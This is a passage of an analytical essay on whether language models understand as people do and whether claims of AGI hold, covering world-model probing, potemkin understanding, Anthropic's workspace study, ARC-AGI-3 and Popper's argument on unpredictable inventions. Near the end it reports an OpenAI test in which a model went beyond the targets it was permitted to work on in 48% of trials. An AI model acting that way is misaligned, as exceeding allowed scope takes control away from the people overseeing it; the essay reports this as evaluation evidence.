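Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones, so the transformer had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues probed the trained model and found that it had only partly done so. Their probe recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of about 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit. Without an accurate map, the model couldn't work out the distances it needed to work out gravity.

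They made three changes:

1. They fed in positions as ordinary numbers instead of bins, so that nearby points started out similar.
2. They added random noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.
3. They shortened the model's memory from 100 past positions to two.

The reason for the third change comes from Newton's physics. A planet with no force on it repeats its last movement exactly, and a force adds a correction in proportion to the acceleration **a**. For a short interval Δ*t*, the next position is roughly

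**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(Δ*t*)².

The two latest positions and the force are therefore enough, and earlier positions add nothing.

With only the first two changes, the model became Keplerian, meaning that it fitted an ellipse to past positions. Probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers cut the model's memory to two positions, the pattern reversed, and probes recovered the force with an *R*² of about 0.999. The model with the longer memory made more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so comparing the two models by their predictions alone would have favored the one that hadn't found the force.

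Liu and colleagues consider their changes minimal and general, and they did not program in a law of gravity. But they chose a memory of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equation. They also gave the sun's gravity the same strength in every orbit, so the model did not have to infer masses. They judged success by probes rather than by Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning test, so the new model might represent the force and still fail to use it in a new task.

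They also acknowledge that a probe finds only what researchers already know to look for. Newton's achievement was seeing that a force was needed at all. The experiment shows that a transformer can come to represent a force, but people still had to recognise it as one.

### From small models to large ones

These models were trained only on coordinates or Othello moves, and they are far smaller than a leading LLM. Researchers use them because the correct world model is known exactly, whereas nobody could write one down for every topic an LLM covers.

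The small models prove that a model can predict almost perfectly without learning the expected world model, so accuracy alone doesn't establish that an LLM has one. They also show that whether a model learns it depends on details of training that could easily be different. They can't show that LLMs lack a world model of gravity or anything else, because LLMs learn from physics textbooks as well as from examples, so that evidence has to come from experiments on LLMs themselves.

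### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam is a valid test of an LLM's grasp of a concept only if LLMs misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. A student who can define a haiku can usually also recognise one and write one, while someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make the same mistake in the definition and in every poem.

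The researchers define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant piece of text as right (1) or wrong (0), and they call the correct interpretation *f*\*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that any person who agrees with *f*\* on *S* agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on *S* but not everywhere. The term comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

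Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychological biases. They first asked for a definition of each concept, since a correct definition would normally show that a person understands it. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, generate new ones and edit existing ones. The potemkin rate is the share of these later questions that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly.

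| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The researchers doubled the error rates for classification so that 1 equals chance, because guessing would get half of those questions right. An overall figure of 0.55 therefore means that the models answered about 28% of the questions wrongly. The other two columns are plain error rates.

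In the best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates rhymes. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no. A person who knew the rule and could hear that the word didn't rhyme would have chosen another.

Mancoridis and colleagues also measured this kind of incoherence directly. They had each model produce either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. Consistency varied widely between models. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03.

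The study is closely relevant to claim A because it tests for errors that people wouldn't make. Its weak point is the assumption that anyone who can define a concept can also use it. That is plausible for rhyme schemes but doubtful for the sunk-cost fallacy. Many students can define the fallacy and still miss it in a rambling Reddit post, the kind of example the researchers used for the psychological biases. The researchers responded to this concern with examples of failures they thought no competent person would make, but results from people taking the same test would have been more convincing.

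All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so the leading models of 2026 may fail in this way at different rates. Whatever the rates, a perfect score on a test designed for people is weak evidence of human-like understanding unless the model's mistakes elsewhere are also like people's.

### Concepts inside a language model

Researchers who look inside LLMs have found more structure than the behavioural tests might suggest. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use their findings to argue that understanding in LLMs comes in tiers:

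- Conceptual understanding: the model links many different descriptions of a thing to a single internal representation, called a feature.
- Understanding of the state of the world: the model connects features into facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding: the model stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact rule that connects them.

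Their main example of the conceptual tier is a Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a pattern across many activations, roughly a direction in the space of all the values they could take. This one became active when the text mentioned the bridge, in several languages and under descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", or when the model received a picture of it. It reached its highest values only for that bridge. Harnad wanted a machine's words to be connected in some way to what its sensors pick up, and a feature that responds to both the name and the picture is at least a step towards that.

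Templeton and colleagues then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model usually answered that it had none, but with this change it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, which shows that the feature affects what the model writes. The technique that found the feature uses a second network to separate overlapping patterns. Researchers still debate whether it always finds features that the model actually uses.

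The evidence for the highest tier includes a phenomenon called grokking. A small network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly starts getting new cases right, and usually becomes simpler inside. It seems to have replaced the memorised answers with a rule.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that it is increasingly hard to argue that LLMs only match surface patterns. But they also find that the higher tiers don't replace the cruder methods. One model may use memorised phrases, rules of thumb and general principles side by side, which they count as a difference from human thinking. The difference may be smaller than they suppose, because people also remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 17 × 23. It is more telling whether a model uses the principle when its rules of thumb no longer apply, and in Vafa and colleagues' test on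 orbits, the three LLMs mostly didn't.

### A workspace in Claude

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a larger kind of structure in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They took the idea from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without our awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that they can all read. We can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

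People can usually put their conscious thoughts into words, so the researchers searched Claude for representations that could influence what it might later say. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how much a tiny change in the activations at layer ℓ would alter the last layer, from which the model reads off its next word. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

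Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the activations at layer ℓ and word *t*, and *t*′ is the same word or any later one. Multiplying the activations by *J*ℓ and converting the result into word scores gives a list of words that the model is disposed to output at some point, even if it never outputs them. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns the J-space.

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered 8, and the word "spider" appeared in the J-space, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. They also asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed all four answers correctly, to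 Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one change would have altered at most one answer.

Anthropic reports that the J-space contains at most a few dozen concepts at any moment, and that they make up under a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed its contents, Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it summarised and wrote rhyming verse worse than a much smaller model. The J-space appeared during pre-training without anyone designing it.

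One result suggests how a model could explain something correctly and still fail to do it. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Naming the language and writing in it evidently use different parts of the network. A similar split between describing and doing could explain some potemkins, though this is conjecture. People have such splits too, since most can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

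These interventions are better evidence than probing alone because they show that the model uses the representations. But the findings come from Anthropic's study of its own model. Anthropic has released the code, and an outside writer reproduced a small example on an open model in *J-Space*, an article on the website Hugging Face. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, wrote a commentary at Anthropic's invitation, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They note that Anthropic was still revising the report while they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

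How far the result counts against claim A depends on how close a resemblance is required. Gurnee and colleagues claim a similarity in function but only a partial one in structure. In the brain, signals circulate in loops between regions, whereas a transformer passes them through its layers in one direction for each word. Information enters the brain's workspace through a sharp competition, and it is unclear whether anything like that happens in Claude. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single words or fragments in the model's vocabulary. Because the researchers began by searching for things the model could say, they might have missed a nonverbal workspace, and people hold images and tunes in mind as well as words. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has any experience.

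### Whether a correct world model would be enough

Suppose that researchers found an accurate world model in an LLM and showed that the LLM relied on it. Gupta and Pruthi argue that this still wouldn't establish human-like understanding. One of their examples is a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter about a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first. Chains of falling dominoes then check for divisors, and if they find one, a particular stretch of dominoes falls. With 641 that stretch never falls. The argument runs as follows:

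1. A world model of the dominoes tracks which are standing and which have fallen, and predicts every fall correctly.
2. Asked why one domino in the stretch never falls, someone with only this model could say that its neighbours never fell, and so on back along the chain.
3. Someone who understands the machine knows that the domino stays up because 641 is prime.
4. So a system could have a complete world model of the dominoes without understanding what they do.

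An obvious reply is to add "641 is prime" to the world model. Gupta and Pruthi object that if a world model may contain any abstraction, nobody could ever show that having a world model isn't enough for understanding, and the theory would explain nothing. They have a point about the theory, but researchers can test whether a particular model represents primality. They could look for that representation, change it, and see whether the model's predictions about the dominoes changed to match. The J-space experiments already work this way with abstract content. For example, when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, "ERROR" appears in its J-space.

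Their other examples are harder to answer. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that checking every step of a proof isn't the same as understanding it, because most people also want to know why the steps come in that order. Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares (such as 13, which is 4 + 9). Many mathematicians can verify it easily but struggle to understand it. A system that tracked each logical step perfectly might also verify a proof without understanding it.

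The last example comes from Karl Popper, whose view of knowledge Deutsch shares. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that electrons in an atom can occupy only certain orbits and jump between them. A person can picture this and still not understand the theory. Bohr needed the jumps because heated elements give off light only at certain frequencies, which the physics of his day couldn't explain. In Popper's view, understanding the theory means seeing it as a solution to that problem.

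Gupta and Pruthi don't claim that AI lacks understanding, and they allow that a machine might understand by some means other than a world model. Their argument therefore doesn't directly support claim A, but it does limit what researchers could prove by probing for board positions or forces. Popper's standard would also be difficult to test on an LLM, since textbooks explain why Bohr needed the jumps and a model can repeat the explanation. A better test would ask the model what problem a new theory was meant to solve, using a theory whose author had not published the reasons for it.

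## Whether current systems already show general intelligence

Some philosophers and scientists think we can recognise general intelligence in a system without looking inside it. In their February 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks judge current models by what they do and conclude that AGI is here. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said much the same about a new model, GPT-6 Astra. These claims are about human-level AI, so they count against claim A only if such performance is also evidence that the models think as people do.

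### The argument from behaviour

Chen and his co-authors start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It needs breadth across many subjects and real depth in each. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but we recognise clear cases without one. With other people, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them, we manage this without trying to "peer inside their heads". In outline, they argue:

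1. We credit other people with general intelligence because it best explains how they behave, talk and solve problems.
2. We should judge machines by the same standard.
3. Current LLMs meet that standard, and even exceed it.
4. So current LLMs have general intelligence.

Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. A doctor reasons this way when she diagnoses measles because it explains a child's rash and fever better than any other illness would.

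For premise 3, the comment sorts the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson summarises:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and his co-authors hold that the leading models have reached the Turing-test and expert levels. They don't require the superhuman level for general intelligence, because almost no human reaches it.

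The evidence for the lowest tier includes a test at San Diego in March 2025, in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for humans. Since a model can't be more human than a human, the judges must have been relying partly on misleading signs. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply they published in *Nature*, make a similar complaint about Eugene Goostman, an earlier chatbot that fooled judges with superficial conversational tricks. The evidence for the expert tier is harder to dismiss, because a model can't win a gold medal in mathematics with such tricks.

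### What a good performance proves

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, raised an old objection to any test based on behaviour. A table listing a reply to every possible message would converse as well as a person, but nobody would call it intelligent. No one could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter, because the example still shows that intelligence isn't the same thing as behaviour. He is right, but Chen and his co-authors can agree, because their argument only requires intelligence to be the best explanation for the behaviour of machines that people can actually build.

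His other objection does more damage. In a grocery shop, we can tell at a glance that a pear grew on a tree. If we knew that skilled people had been making imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. In the same way, what we know about a machine's origin should affect what we infer from its answers. A little probability theory shows how:

odds of understanding after a pass = odds before × P(pass, if it understands) ÷ P(pass, if it only imitates)

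We can apply the same standard to people and machines, as premise 2 requires, and still learn much more from a person's exam result than from a machine's. Suppose that 90% of people who understand some piece of physics would answer a question correctly, but only 1% of bluffers would. If a stranger answers correctly, the odds that she understands go up by a factor of 90. Now suppose that an LLM's training text included the question and its answer, so that it would have a 90% chance of answering correctly even without understanding. Its correct answer doesn't change the odds that it understands.

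Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. Engineers optimise LLMs to produce the outward signs of thought, so it is no surprise that LLMs show them. This is a good reason to discount LLMs' results on familiar exams. The argument is much weaker for problems whose solutions appear in no training text, because a system that only imitates would have no solution to copy.

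Another reply rejects the comparison with people altogether. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature*, objects that Chen and his co-authors treat people and LLMs as two black boxes when only people are one. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. We may infer intelligence from behaviour only when we have no other sufficient explanation of it.
2. We have no other explanation of human behaviour, because nobody fully understands how the mind produces it.
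3. We do have one for LLMs, which people designed to predict words by statistical optimisation.
4. So we may infer intelligence from human behaviour but not from the behaviour of LLMs.

Vannacci adds in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a fuller account in Italian, that a system can be too complicated to follow step by step and still be explainable in principle.

Premise 3 is doubtful. "Predicting the next word" describes the task on which developers trained the network, but not how the network does it. Evolution selected brains for survival and reproduction, but we don't think that fully explains how people do algebra. When Anthropic's researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude, they learned something about the model that they could not have learned from its training objective. Bergen, quoted by Johnson, says of LLMs that "we do not understand why we were successful".

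Premise 1 also has the awkward consequence that if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, it would no longer be reasonable to call people intelligent. Vannacci doesn't think AGI is impossible, but he would want to see behaviour that a machine's known mechanism cannot fully explain. No computer could provide that, since its program and hardware explain everything it does. The part of his objection that still holds is Maudlin's point that we know a lot about where LLMs come from and should take it into account.

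Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, thinks evidence is irrelevant to the question. We know that the stage magicians Penn and Teller aren't doing real magic, however good the trick, because we know that they use sleight of hand and illusion. Feser thinks we likewise know that computers aren't intelligent, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. This is Searle's argument again, and the comparison with magic assumes that it succeeds. We can rule out magic because no sleight of hand could produce it, but nobody knows which physical processes, other than whatever neurons do, can produce thought.

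### Four of the ten objections

Chen and his co-authors answer ten objections in their comment, several of them very briefly. The four objections that matter most here concern world models, learning, errors and goals.

Critics say that LLMs lack a model of the world. The comment replies that having one "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". An LLM can tell you what would happen if you dropped an egg on a pillow instead of a stone floor. But in Vafa and colleagues' test, three LLMs from 2025 mostly failed to recognise gravity in a list of numbers. By the comment's standard, those LLMs had world models for some situations and not for others.

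LLMs also need far more data than a child does. The authors answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. This shows that slow learners can become skilful, which nobody had denied. But most of us would guess that the master who took a year would pick up a new game faster, and learning new games is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence.

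On false statements, or "hallucinations", they point out that people also have false memories and state them confidently. Commenters on Daily Nous replied that the errors are of different kinds. A philosophy professor can usually tell you which topics she knows less well, and her mistakes tend to be on those topics. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a supporting experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdict. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people frequently withheld judgment and gave their reasons, whereas the models tended to give confident ratings even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input. The experiment dates from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may be more cautious. It is evidence for claim A because it suggests that people and LLMs think differently even when they reach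 the same verdict, but it doesn't show that LLMs lack general intelligence.

The objection about goals is the hardest for the authors to answer. They grant that LLMs do not form independent goals, and compare them to an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers but only when someone asks. Such an oracle would certainly be intelligent. One could even ask it which problem to work on next, so a lack of initiative need not mean a lack of ability. But deciding, unprompted, that something needs doing is a cognitive task that people perform all day, and the authors defined general intelligence by the tasks people can do. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed the same inconsistency in their answer about bodies. They define AGI by human abilities, yet call it an "anthropocentric bias" to include abilities that involve movement. Their example is Stephen Hawking, who communicated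 through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. But Hawking had grown up with a working body, so his case is not evidence about a mind that never had one.

The comment is most convincing as a reply to people who would accept nothing short of perfection, and less convincing in showing that current models can do almost everything a human mind can. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply on a philosophy blog, suggests that human-level intelligence is a loose collection of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the comment's title is partly yes and partly no.

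### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the start of "the AGI era" and said that in his personal view "we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, as he had done before, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’*. Huang has a commercial interest in Astra. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more to come.

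Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* explains that, under the agreement OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, an independent panel of experts has to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The article raises the question of how the panel would decide. Brockman's remark was a personal opinion, not a formal declaration by OpenAI, and neither he nor Huang offered a definition or a test.

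In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the years. These include Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, in which a machine must produce something its designers cannot explain. Others require a body, such as the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. The society concludes that no generally accepted test for AGI exists and that nobody has tested Astra on some of the abilities these tests require. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

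The society also reports that Astra's scores are uneven. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On tests of practical computer work, it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A skilled person wouldn't get 100% on every test either, but a person as good at mathematics as Astra would probably find much of the computer work easy, so Astra's profile is not a human one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we should expect this, because intelligence is not a single quantity on which people and machines can be ranked. On this view, neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant result on one kind of test settles whether a system has general intelligence, which weakens the cases for and against Astra about equally.

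### ARC-AGI-3

The result most often cited for Astra comes from a test designed to be hard to pass by imitation. François Chollet, who created the first version, set out the idea behind it in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy as much skill as they like with enough training data. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights in his formula, intelligence over a range of tasks is the average of

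difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience).

If two systems become equally good at a game, the one that started with less knowledge of it and needed less practice is more intelligent.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small video games. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the player gets no instructions and has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then plan. The designers chose games that people can solve. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, keeps the main set of games private so that developers can't train on them.

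ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on the same set, 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A model plays by answering a long series of requests. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, only the notes the model saves carry over from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, and it compresses the earlier part of a long session so that the model can keep using it.

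The whole test also cost less in the adapter, at $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that, where both harnesses led to a solution, runs in the adapter used 49% less text and were about 3.7 times as fast. It also notes that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two figures come from different harnesses.

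| Model | Harness | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | TNW |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning set to none | Provider Adapter | 96.7% | TNW |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | TNW |

The right figure for comparing one company's model with another's is 62.7%. But TNW's headline goes too far if it means that the harness solved the games, because the adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, gives the model back its own earlier thoughts and adds no knowledge of the rules. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same two features took Sol from the first level of one game to completing all six, but only tripled its scores overall, so most of the jump from Sol to Astra seems to come from the model. Strands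 Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, however, claims that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% officially, reached 99.95% with the Strands harness. The developers were testing their own product, but if ARC Prize confirmed the result, the harness would deserve much more of the credit.

The higher score is more relevant to claim A, because people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It also turned games it had never seen into compact sets of explicit logical rules, and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. The small Othello networks, by contrast, had picked up rules of thumb. This is some of the best evidence yet that an AI system can form a world model of something new and act on it.

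This result still doesn't amount to general intelligence, and ARC Prize warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. The games are small, and the player has to work out an aim that somebody else chose, whereas Deutsch asks for a system that chooses its own. The action counts also leave out thinking. In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one reader proposed comparing people and machines that use the same amount of energy and space. Astra would do badly in that comparison, since the test costs $19,000 to run.

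### New mathematics

An original discovery is better evidence of general intelligence than an exam, because no training text contains it. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Mathematicians have worked on the problem for decades, and a million-dollar prize is offered for a solution. AGI Society notes that an unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the argument, and that Astra was used only to formalise and verify it. The discovery therefore should not be counted as Astra's. The proposed proof had not yet been independently checked when the society wrote.

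Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes has no logical gaps, but someone must still confirm that the formal theorem is the one mathematicians care about, which can be tricky when the definitions are long.

If the proof holds up, the next question is how original it is. In February Quattrociocchi and colleagues discussed earlier AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Citing Terence Tao, they said that the models had mostly searched and recombined existing techniques very quickly, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. Many people have tried to solve Navier–Stokes, so obscurity can't explain why it stayed open. The proof might still recombine known techniques, but so does a great deal of good human mathematics, so this would not put the models below human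 level. It matters more for Deutsch's version of claim A, which requires new explanations. A computer can certify that the proof is valid, but only mathematicians who read it can say whether it contains an idea that explains why the theorem is true, and that will take them much longer.

Success in mathematics may not carry over to subjects where answers are harder to check. Programs can check whether a proof is valid, so developers can train a model on millions of problems. No program can check whether an experiment was worth doing or whether its result means what the researcher thinks.

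### Capacities said to be missing

Critics of the AGI claims often name particular abilities that current systems lack. Four come up repeatedly, and ARC-AGI-3 bears on most of them.

Continual learning means improving permanently through experience. In January 2026 Hassabis said that nobody had solved it, and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results don't show that anyone has since. Astra learned the rules of each game while playing, but it kept what it learned in its notes and preserved reasoning, and its weights didn't change. A person who had played a hundred such games would be better at the next hundred. To show continual learning, a model would have to improve from game to game in the same way and keep the improvement without relying on a transcript of earlier games.

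Lasting memory is an easier requirement to meet, since a notebook can provide some of it. Progress has been real, and nearly all of it has come from the harness. Preserved reasoning and compression raised Astra's score by 37 percentage points, so even a strong model does much worse without them. But the games are short, and remembering the first level while playing the sixth is much easier than remembering, after a year in a job, which customer prefers phone calls. Compression also requires choosing what to discard, and the effects of a wrong choice may appear only months later.

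The third capacity is learning from few examples, and the critics' case has weakened most here. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, argued in February that a baby recognises a pattern where an LLM learns through sheer quantity of data. In a new game, Astra now usually needs fewer moves than a person. But developers trained it on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and Chollet's formula counts that experience too. Defenders of LLMs can answer that people also inherit a great deal from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Nobody knows how to convert that inheritance into an amount of text, so for now it is unclear whether people or LLMs need less experience overall.

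Consistency means doing about equally well on tasks that differ only slightly, and acting in line with what one says. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) finds that LLMs pass many psychological tests designed for people, but that small changes to a task can cause them to make mistakes. It also describes a "knowing-doing gap" between what models say in text and what they do as agents, similar to the potemkins described by Mancoridis and colleagues. A reader of Leiter Reports described how the statistician Gary Smith asked current LLMs to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew a good possum, but the labels were close to random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for instance. Another reader blamed the way developers attach image software to language models and expected a fix within one to three years.

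Training does reduce some inconsistencies. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets it had permission to work on. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and a model can behave well in one test and badly in a slightly different situation, which is what critics mean by inconsistency. Outside researchers could change the details of the task, keep the limits the same, and see whether Astra still observes them.

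## The argument that inventions cannot be predicted

The best-known argument for claim B, that nobody can reliably date a future invention, comes from Karl Popper, who was attacking Marxism and had no particular interest in technology. He used "historicism" to mean the belief that history follows laws or patterns that let us predict a society's future. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (2024) explains that historicists thought knowing such a law justified large-scale political action to remove obstacles to history's progress, and that Popper wanted to deny revolutionaries that justification. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he claimed to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that nobody can predict the course of history.

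McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the preface's five steps, which are roughly these:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can tell us how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the course of human history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
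5. So historicism fails, because its main aim is out of reach.

Thomas Malthus, for example, expected population growth to end in mass starvation. He couldn't have known what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population.

Only step 2 matters for inventions. Popper's reason was that, if knowledge grows at all, we cannot know today what we shall know only tomorrow. He found this convincing in itself but admitted that it wasn't a logical proof, and he referred readers to a formal proof he had given elsewhere. That proof concludes that no predictor, whether a person or a machine, can work out its own future results ahead of time. If a computer will first reach some result on Tuesday, it can't predict that result on Monday, because then it would have reached it on Monday. Popper also applied this to whole societies of scientists.

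McDonough traces step 2 to Popper's belief that the world is unruly, more like a cloud than a clock. But the point about tomorrow's knowledge would hold even in an orderly world. It does depend on who is making the prediction, since a traveller from a country with wheels could easily have told a people without them what they might one day invent.

### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre turned Popper's point into a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that within ten years somebody will invent the wheel. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, a hub and some spokes, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* draws the same moral, that any attempt to predict the wheel would have been an act of inventing it. The reasoning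 is short:

1. To predict the invention of the wheel, you have to say what a wheel is.
2. To be the first to say what a wheel is, is to invent it.
3. So nobody can predict the invention of the wheel before somebody invents it.

Premise 2 is plausible for the wheel, because having the idea was a large part of inventing it. It is less plausible for a fusion power station, which physicists can describe in detail and engineers have spent decades trying to make practical. Premise 1 is easier to dispute, because the forecaster could have predicted something about the wheel without knowing what a wheel was, for example that people would find a much easier way to move heavy loads.

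MacIntyre called inventions like this "radical conceptual innovation" and counted them as one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. McIntyre describes the other three in *Practical Reason and Teleology*. People cannot fully predict their own actions, they know little about what others intend, and accidents happen that nobody could have known about in advance. These can delay an invention even when somebody has the idea. An inventor may lose interest, a company may hide its progress from a rival, or a fire may destroy a workshop.

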